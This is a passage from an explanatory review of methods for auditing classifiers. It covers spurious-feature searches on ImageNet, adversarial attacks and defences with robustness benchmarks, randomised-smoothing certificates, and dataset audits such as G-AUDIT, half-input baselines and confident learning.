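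Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. They sorted the existing photographs instead of adding noise to them. An image's spuriosity is the average activation of the spurious neurons for its class, measured in standard deviations from the class average. Otters in water rank higher than otters on land. For each class, they compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images.

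All 89 networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points on average. The gap in each class was similar across networks, with an average correlation of 0.69. They conclude that the training data influence these biases far more than the training method does. This is compatible with underspecification, because the data can make a shortcut useful to every network while chance affects how heavily each copy relies on it. The gaps may overstate reliance on spurious features, since an otter on land might be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

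In 15.7% of the classes, networks were less accurate on the high-ranked images. The gap was 54.2 points for car wheels, where the high-ranked images often showed a whole car. ImageNet has separate classes for cars, so the feature that was evidence for "car wheel" was even stronger evidence for another class. Many of these images contained several objects or had a questionable label, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test set.

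A network may use a bird feeder as evidence for a hummingbird without classifying an empty feeder as a hummingbird. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked specifically for features that can trigger a prediction on their own. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most within a class, and generated an image to illustrate each combination. Labelling all 1,000 classes took one person about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

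For each of 100 of these features, they collected 75 real photographs that showed the feature but not the object, such as graffiti without a freight car. They called the collection Spurious ImageNet. Its main measure is the AUC for separating these photographs from real examples of the class, using the network's confidence in that class.

The ResNet-50 used to find the features had an average AUC of 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a newer network, scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version with about 21,000. Some of the spurious objects, including bird feeders, have their own classes in the larger version, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing them. These networks date from 2023 or earlier. The absolute scores are also somewhat pessimistic, because the researchers kept only photographs that had fooled at least two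 of four networks.

Both groups tried fixes that require little computation. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five networks on low-ranked images, which reduced the average gap to below 5 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the spurious features' positive contributions from the class score without any retraining. This raised their ResNet-50's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, but ConvNeXt-L's only from 0.803 to 0.819.

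These searches still miss shortcuts. Neuhaus and colleagues found the hummingbird's feeder and the freight car's graffiti, which the neuron-by-neuron search had missed. Singla and Feizi stopped at five neurons per class, although the lower-ranked neurons were more often spurious, so a longer search would probably have found more. They also expected their method to have trouble with features with no clear location, such as a person's race. Moayeri and colleagues did find signs of one such bias in a well-known collection of celebrity faces, where neurons that helped predict hair colour responded to the face instead of the hair. Earlier research on shortcuts in this collection had focused on gender.

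## Tests with adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack searches for the small change to an input that most damages one network's prediction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that these changes, now known as adversarial perturbations, can be too small for a person to notice. In one demonstration, they altered a set of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had classified correctly. The copies looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich.

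To find a perturbation r for an image x, they chose a wrong class and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, wrong class)

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes a search for the smallest perturbation of an image that changes a network's prediction. The search tries different values of c, a constant that sets how much weight to give to keeping the perturbation small relative to producing the new prediction. It succeeded for every image and network tested. Programs that generate counterfactual explanations make the same trade-off between a small change and a new prediction.

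Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label.

Some perturbations also carry over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed images to fool one small network, and 20.3% of those images fooled a second network, while stronger random noise fooled it on none of the images. Some perturbations worked on networks trained on a separate set of images. An attacker who can't see inside a network can therefore prepare an attack on a substitute and then use it on the target.

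### Size limits and the fast gradient sign method

A large enough change can defeat any classifier. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to half the brightness range can turn every image the same uniform grey. Researchers therefore set a size limit, ε, and count only perturbations within it. The most common limit, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

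Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the perturbation limit. If a network is right on 90 of 100 images and an attack changes 40 of those 90 predictions, its robust accuracy is 50%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that tiny changes are effective because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but together they add

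3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, their effects would mostly cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the shift from deliberate changes. This ratio grows with the number of values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, deliberate changes would have nearly 400 times the effect of random ones.

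The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to deep networks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, then moves each value by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

perturbation = ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

The fast gradient sign method takes a single backward pass through the network. On handwritten digits, with the change to each pixel limited to 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

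Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method for defence by adding attacked images to the training data, which reduced the error rate under attack to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because random noise seldom produces the changes that cause errors.

Their explanation assumes that a deep network is almost linear in the small region around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the network usually applies different linear formulas to an image and its attacked version. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Their explanation still accounts for the vulnerability of linear classifiers, but it is at best part of the explanation for deep networks.

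### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Because a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, one large step can miss the most damaging perturbation. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ loss))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value beyond the limit back to it. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2. If the gradient makes the pixel brighter at every step, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so Π returns it to 108.

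In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches found many different perturbations with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that a much more damaging perturbation could still exist where such searches rarely find it.

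They then trained networks to resist the attack by solving

minimise over the weights: average of [maximum over allowed perturbations δ of loss(x + δ, label)]

In adversarial training, the program attacks each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. This requires a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step method with a large limit on perturbation size, the networks learned to handle that method's narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Very small networks trained against the stronger attack predicted the same class for every image.

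Their CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with the one-step method, 50.0% with seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% with 20 steps. Because these results differ for the same network, a figure for accuracy under attack is hard to interpret unless the attack is specified.

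### Defences that hid their gradients

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked largely by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. These networks still had adversarial perturbations, but the usual search could not find them.

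Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack how to change the image. Athalye and colleagues got round this by running the defended network normally to compute its output, then treating the rounding step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but accurate enough to guide the attack.

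Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it, which makes any single gradient unreliable. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging gradients over many random alterations. A third kind processed the image in a long loop, in which gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. For these, they searched directly among the images that the loop could produce.

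"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences against adversarial examples, seven of which relied on hiding gradients. Its new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. Four had an accuracy of 0% under the attacks when tested without any adversarial training that their inventors had combined with them. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

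Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that only sees the network's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- An attack with no size limit sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds perturbations that the gradient search misses.
- Raising the size limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

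Each sign means that an attack isn't benefiting from an advantage it has. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence with none of these signs as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that some defences hide their gradients without showing the usual signs, so the list isn't a conclusive test.

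### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Some evaluations went wrong because researchers had to choose the attack and its settings themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove most of those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

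Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient almost vanishes when a network is extremely confident, and a developer can make any network more confident by multiplying all its class scores by 1,000, which changes none of its predictions. The other version uses a loss designed to be immune to this. For a correctly classified image, the loss is

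−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, it is −2/4, or −0.5. With scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000, it is still −0.5.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the input and keeps those that bring the network closer to a wrong prediction. It uses only the network's output scores, so hiding the gradients doesn't stop it.

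The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. One is the network from Mądry and colleagues. The others are defences by Matan Atzmon, Chang Xiao and Tianyu Pang, each with colleagues.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | New loss | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
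| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Pang's network had no robustness, but it would have seemed almost immune to someone who tested it with only the cross-entropy attack. On Xiao's network, the attack that ignores gradients did better than the three that use them, which is one of the five warning signs. On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other.

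For 48 of 49 networks without random components, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

RobustBench, a public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The ranking excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that run a search for every prediction. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. RobustBench also flags results that may be unreliable and accepts lower robust-accuracy figures from attacks designed for a particular defence.

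Testing with a fixed set of attacks can still overestimate a network's robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, cites a newer attack that lowered the accuracy of 16 of 20 defended networks further than AutoAttack had. It also describes the 2025 failure of a popular defence that uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. Earlier tests had computed the defence's gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes, and the failure closely resembled those of 2018.

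The choice of limit on the perturbation also matters, because a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may have little defence against a slight warping of the image. Talluri cites tests of 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at up to 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

### The state of play and the cost in accuracy

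Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but seldom the accuracy of a comparable network trained in the ordinary way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds these comparisons for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives averages for each of the four tracks and the results for each track's most robust network, in percent. It also gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

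| Images and limit | Networks | Average accuracy: unaltered / attacked | Cost | Most robust network: unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 / 53.44 | 7.6 | 93.6 / 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 / 76.36 | 3.5 | 95.51 / 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 / 32.12 | 17.5 | 75.13 / 44.78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 / 46.69 | 8.5 | 78.80 / 62.12 |

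Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved considerably since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8%. The top network on RobustBench reached 66.56% in 2021, and the current one reaches 75.28%. But an attacker can still change about a fifth of the current network's correct predictions. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, remains much harder. The newest networks in the comparison date from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

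The accuracy losses are rough estimates. For about half the robust networks, Bunzel could not find an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the range from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0. The results for ordinary networks also come from published papers and collections of trained models, so they reflect different training methods. About a quarter of the robust networks on the first CIFAR-10 track had extra training data, which probably makes the loss there look smaller than it is.

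A few robust networks lose little accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust network on the ℓ2 track was slightly more accurate on these images than the ordinary network it was compared with, although the two had related, not identical, designs.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A failed attack doesn't prove that no damaging perturbation exists, so the robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true figure for a given limit on perturbation size. A certificate provides a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within that limit can change a prediction. The bounds are seldom as close as they were for one network that classifies handwritten digits, whose true robust accuracy must lie between the proven 93.32% and the 93.96% measured with AutoAttack.

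Checking every possible perturbation exactly takes too much computation for a large network. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier around the network. This classifier makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common prediction.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the new classifier's prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

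R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ is the probability that the network predicts the most common class on a noisy copy, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced those probabilities. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among networks that predict the top class for 90% of the original cloud, that percentage falls fastest for a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, moving the image by a distance d lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64, where the prediction could change. The probability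 is at least as high for every other such network, so the guarantee holds whatever the network's design.

In practice, a program has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. The number of copies also limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all get the same prediction, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius it can certify from those copies is therefore about 1.23, even if the classifier is robust to larger perturbations.

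More noise allows a larger radius but also hides detail that the network needs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by about eight steps each. Later methods may have improved on these 2019 results.

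The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and covers only ℓ2 distance. The ImageNet track of RobustBench allows every value in a 224 by 224 colour image to change by 4/255, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, far beyond any radius in the table. Cohen and colleagues proved that the class probabilities alone can't justify a guarantee beyond R in any direction. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other researchers have sought versions that certify regions of different shapes, and some have proved limits on the whole approach.

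A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is right or that the reason for it is sound. Suppose a knee classifier relies on a hospital's tag, which turns a mid-grey patch of 20 by 20 pixels white. The tag changes 400 values by 0.5, an ℓ2 distance of 10. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 could be valid for both the tagged and the untagged image, even though the classifier classifies one as arthritic and the other as healthy because of the tag.

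### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial perturbations work because the network has learned real patterns that people can't see but that help it classify new images. Training rewards these patterns like any others that predict the label. If this is right, an auditor can't conclude from an adversarial perturbation alone that the network has learned something meaningless.

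"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) defines a feature as a function f that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose the classes are equally common, and a faint pattern has the value +1 in 90% of the images in class +1 and −1 in the rest, with these proportions reversed in class −1. The average of y × f(x) is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a tiny perturbation can reverse the pattern in any image, an attacker can make its value the opposite of the label in every image. The average under attack is then −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

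Ilyas and colleagues built a data set to show that networks can learn from such features alone. They chose a random target class for each ordinary training photograph, perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and recorded the class as its label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the labels seemed random.

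They trained a new network on these photographs, and it classified ordinary, correctly labeled photographs with good accuracy. It could hardly have learned the classes from the visible content, because pictures of dogs were about equally likely to have any label. It must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs. If the perturbations had only exploited accidents in the first network, the second should have done little better than guessing.

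Ilyas and colleagues also created training images meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. They started from randomly chosen images and changed them until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original training images. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When the researchers built the images from a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The results were the same with other network designs, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encoded the first network's weights.

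The theory also explains why perturbations made for one network can fool another, because networks trained on similar data learn similar features. But it doesn't account for every perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary images. They reply that useful but fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable, even if other causes exist.

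*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the remaining cases adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. An auditor could try to identify these bugs by testing each perturbation on several independently trained networks. A perturbation that fools most of them probably exploits a pattern in the data, while one that fools only the original network is more likely to be a bug. The test is inexact because networks of different designs may learn different patterns.

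*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are. If they are as useful as the natural content of images, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task. The paper concludes that the patterns are not real features in this sense. This is compatible with the relabelling experiment, because a pattern can, like a shortcut, predict the labels in one collection of photographs and be of little use for anything else.

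If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a faithful heat map of a standard network should sometimes highlight patterns that look like noise. They warn that explanations designed to look sensible can hide features the network uses, and they argue that making explanations both faithful and understandable requires changing how the network is trained.

Failing an adversarial test is weak evidence that a network relies on a shortcut like the hospital's tag, because almost every network with ordinary training fails. In the terms used for planted flaws, the test's false alarm rate would be close to 100%. Passing is also weak evidence that a network has no such shortcut. A bold tag is a robust feature by the definition above, because no tiny perturbation can remove it. Adversarial training does not penalize reliance on the tag, and might even increase it by making fainter signs of disease less dependable.

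### Images on which robust networks disagree

Several studies have found that adversarially trained networks resemble human vision more closely than standard ones. For example, images designed to change a robust network's response often affect people's judgements too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how far the resemblance goes by creating images on which robust networks disagree.

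The researchers used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships. For each pair of networks, a program searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently assigned to one class and the other to a different class. The search used only the networks' outputs, so hidden gradients could not affect it. They kept three images for each combination of networks and classes, 1,008 in all. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image.

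Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on adversarial images that targeted it. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the mismatch, because the majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The design partly determines these figures. The two networks being compared always disagreed, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. One network could still have matched people's choices much more often than the rest. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network matched them at least 85.5% of the time. The real result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but the 50%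 average does not measure how often robust networks agree with people in general.

This constraint doesn't apply when the tested networks had no part in creating the image. The four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images created with other pairs of networks. Another seventeen robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, so they reproduced much of human judgement, but two people agreed with each other more often, 81.3% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs, because these images came from a search for disagreement between robust networks.

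Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people. They point out that adversarial training controls a network's predictions only within a tiny distance of natural images, and many of the generated images probably lie outside that range. The study covered only networks trained for the ImageNet limit of 4/255, with one trained copy of each. People may have similar blind spots, but researchers can't easily tailor images to one person's visual system as they can to a network.

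## Audits of data sets and labels

An auditor who has the training data can look for shortcuts and wrong labels before anyone trains a network. The findings are relevant to every network trained on that data, but only tests on a network can show which of the shortcuts it learned.

### Utility and detectability

A spurious feature can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a network can detect it in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, one score for how well it predicts the label (utility) and another for how well it can be detected in the input (detectability).

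Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 when the label is certain. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty left after learning the attribute. G-AUDIT corrects the result for chance and rescales it, so that 1 means the attribute determines the label. In the invented example of knee X-rays from two hospitals, 80% of the tagged images and 10% of the untagged ones show arthritis. The uncertainty about a random image's label is 0.993 bits, and knowing whether the image has a tag reduces it to 0.595 bits. The tag's utility is therefore about 0.40.

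To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the input. They hold out each part of the data in turn, so every prediction is for an example the network was not trained on. The score is the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

This score can be misleading if the attribute is associated with the label. In *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) invented an attribute that was more common in malignant skin lesions but did not change the images. Networks still predicted it much better than chance, because they could recognise malignancy and guess the attribute from that. G-AUDIT avoids the problem by training a separate network for each label, using only the examples with that label. It skips this step when the label is a consequence of the input, such as whether a patient died, because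 looking only at patients with the same outcome can create false associations. For example, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are otherwise unrelated.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions. They excluded images with any missing attribute. The task was to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

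| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could predict an image's original height even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly detectable, but using it as a shortcut would not help a network predict the label.

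A utility of 0.05 is a modest association. If the label and a two-valued attribute were both evenly divided, a utility of 0.05 would mean they matched about 63% of the time. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an easily detectable mark with a similar utility to images, trained networks on them, and tested the networks on images where the mark always indicated the wrong class. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a real association is unlikely to reverse completely.

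In 32 of 36 experiments with planted artefacts, Pavlak and colleagues' version correctly identified the artefact as visible. The other four involved light image compression, which had almost no effect on the networks' accuracy.

G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes. It could find a shortcut such as the chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays only if the records showed which patients had a drain, though Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would find such shortcuts automatically. It also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss a pair that predicts the label only in combination. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw, because the attribute may be a legitimate clue.

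### Models trained on half the input

For tasks that compare two things, an auditor can look for unrecorded shortcuts by hiding one of them. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone should not be enough to decide this.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, using individual words and pairs of neighbouring words as features. On SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with about 35%.

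The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. Online workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never". For a sentence that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". They often made sentences that might be true longer by adding a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors".

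Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three leading models on both sentences. The best model classified 86.5% of the SNLI test set correctly. It scored 93.4% on the examples that the half-input classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. This suggests that the model relied on the clues, though it must also have learned something else to do so well on the second group. Examples in that group may also be harder for other reasons, including wrong labels.

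The test misses shortcuts that require both halves of the input. In SNLI, 8.8% of the sentences that had to be true given the caption used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could learn to check for this overlap, but a classifier that never sees the caption could not.

Shortcuts like these are common but depend on who writes the data. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which half-input models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten data sets. For *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian collection, both lay people and experts wrote test sentences. Half-input models were right on about 60% of the lay-written examples and did up to 14% worse on the expert-written ones. However, the models were trained only on lay writing, so the experts may have had habits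 that the models could not learn.

Deleting the easy examples does not reliably solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers removed every contradiction containing the word "no", the word would become a sign that a sentence was not a contradiction.

### Guessing which data set an image came from

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced a test called "Name That Dataset" in 2011. They trained a classifier to identify which of 12 image collections a picture came from. It did much better than chance, which should not have been possible if all the collections were fair samples of the visual world.

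Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with larger and more varied collections. They trained a network on a million images from each of three collections gathered from the internet, and it identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 80% for 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three from six collections. As a control, they also divided a single collection at random into artificial "data sets", so that networks could learn the sources only by memorising individual images.

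Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of this success comes from traces of image size. The collections contain images of different sizes, and shrinking a large image leaves different fine patterns from shrinking a small one. They note that a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks that successfully used these traces to identify the source of artificial images with no meaningful content.

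When they instead grouped real images by content, using features from a network designed to ignore such traces, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. This may understate the differences in content, because automatic grouping tends to separate images by their largest differences, such as people versus landscapes, and could miss a smaller but consistent difference between collections.

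Either kind of difference can be dangerous for an audit. If most of the malignant lesions come from one clinic, a network can use traces of that clinic's image size as a shortcut, even if people can't tell its photographs from those of other clinics. Image height can be detected in the skin-lesion data, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

### Confident learning

To find wrong labels, an auditor can look for examples where a network confidently disagrees with the label. The best-known version of this idea is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe in *Confident Learning*. In this invented example, eight images have the label "dog" or "fox":

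| Image | Label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Confident class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | dog |
| B | dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |
| C | dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | dog |
| D | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | fox |
| E | fox | 0.20 | 0.80 | fox |
| F | fox | 0.30 | 0.70 | fox |
| G | fox | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| H | fox | 0.75 | 0.25 | dog |

1. Train a network on part of the data and use it to compute probabilities for the rest, repeating this until every image has probabilities from a network that did not train on it.
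2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among images with that label. Here the thresholds are 0.70 for dog and 0.55 for fox.
3. Assign each image to the class whose threshold it reaches, or to the more probable class if it reaches both. Image G reaches neither, so it doesn't count, even though the network slightly favours dog.
4. Estimate the number of errors. One of the four "dog" images seems to be a fox. One of the three "fox" images that count seems to be a dog, which scales up to 1.33 of all four. The total is 2.33 out of eight, or 29%.
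5. Rank the images by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. The lowest are D (−0.80) and H (−0.50), and these are the two to check.

Using a separate threshold for each class accounts for the network being generally more confident about dogs than foxes. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. These conditions allow some error in the network's probabilities, but they require the chance of a wrong label to depend only on the true class. This is often untrue of real data, because people are more likely to mislabel a blurred fox than a clear one.

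Confident learning can also go wrong if the network relies on a shortcut. Suppose a network trained on the two invented hospitals' knee X-rays has learned to use only the tag, and gives tagged images an 80% probability of arthritis and untagged ones 10%. The thresholds are then 0.72 for arthritis and 0.77 for healthy. The method therefore classes every tagged image as arthritic and every untagged one as healthy, and flags all 1,500 exceptions even if their labels are correct. Deleting those images would leave data in which the tag predicts arthritis perfectly.

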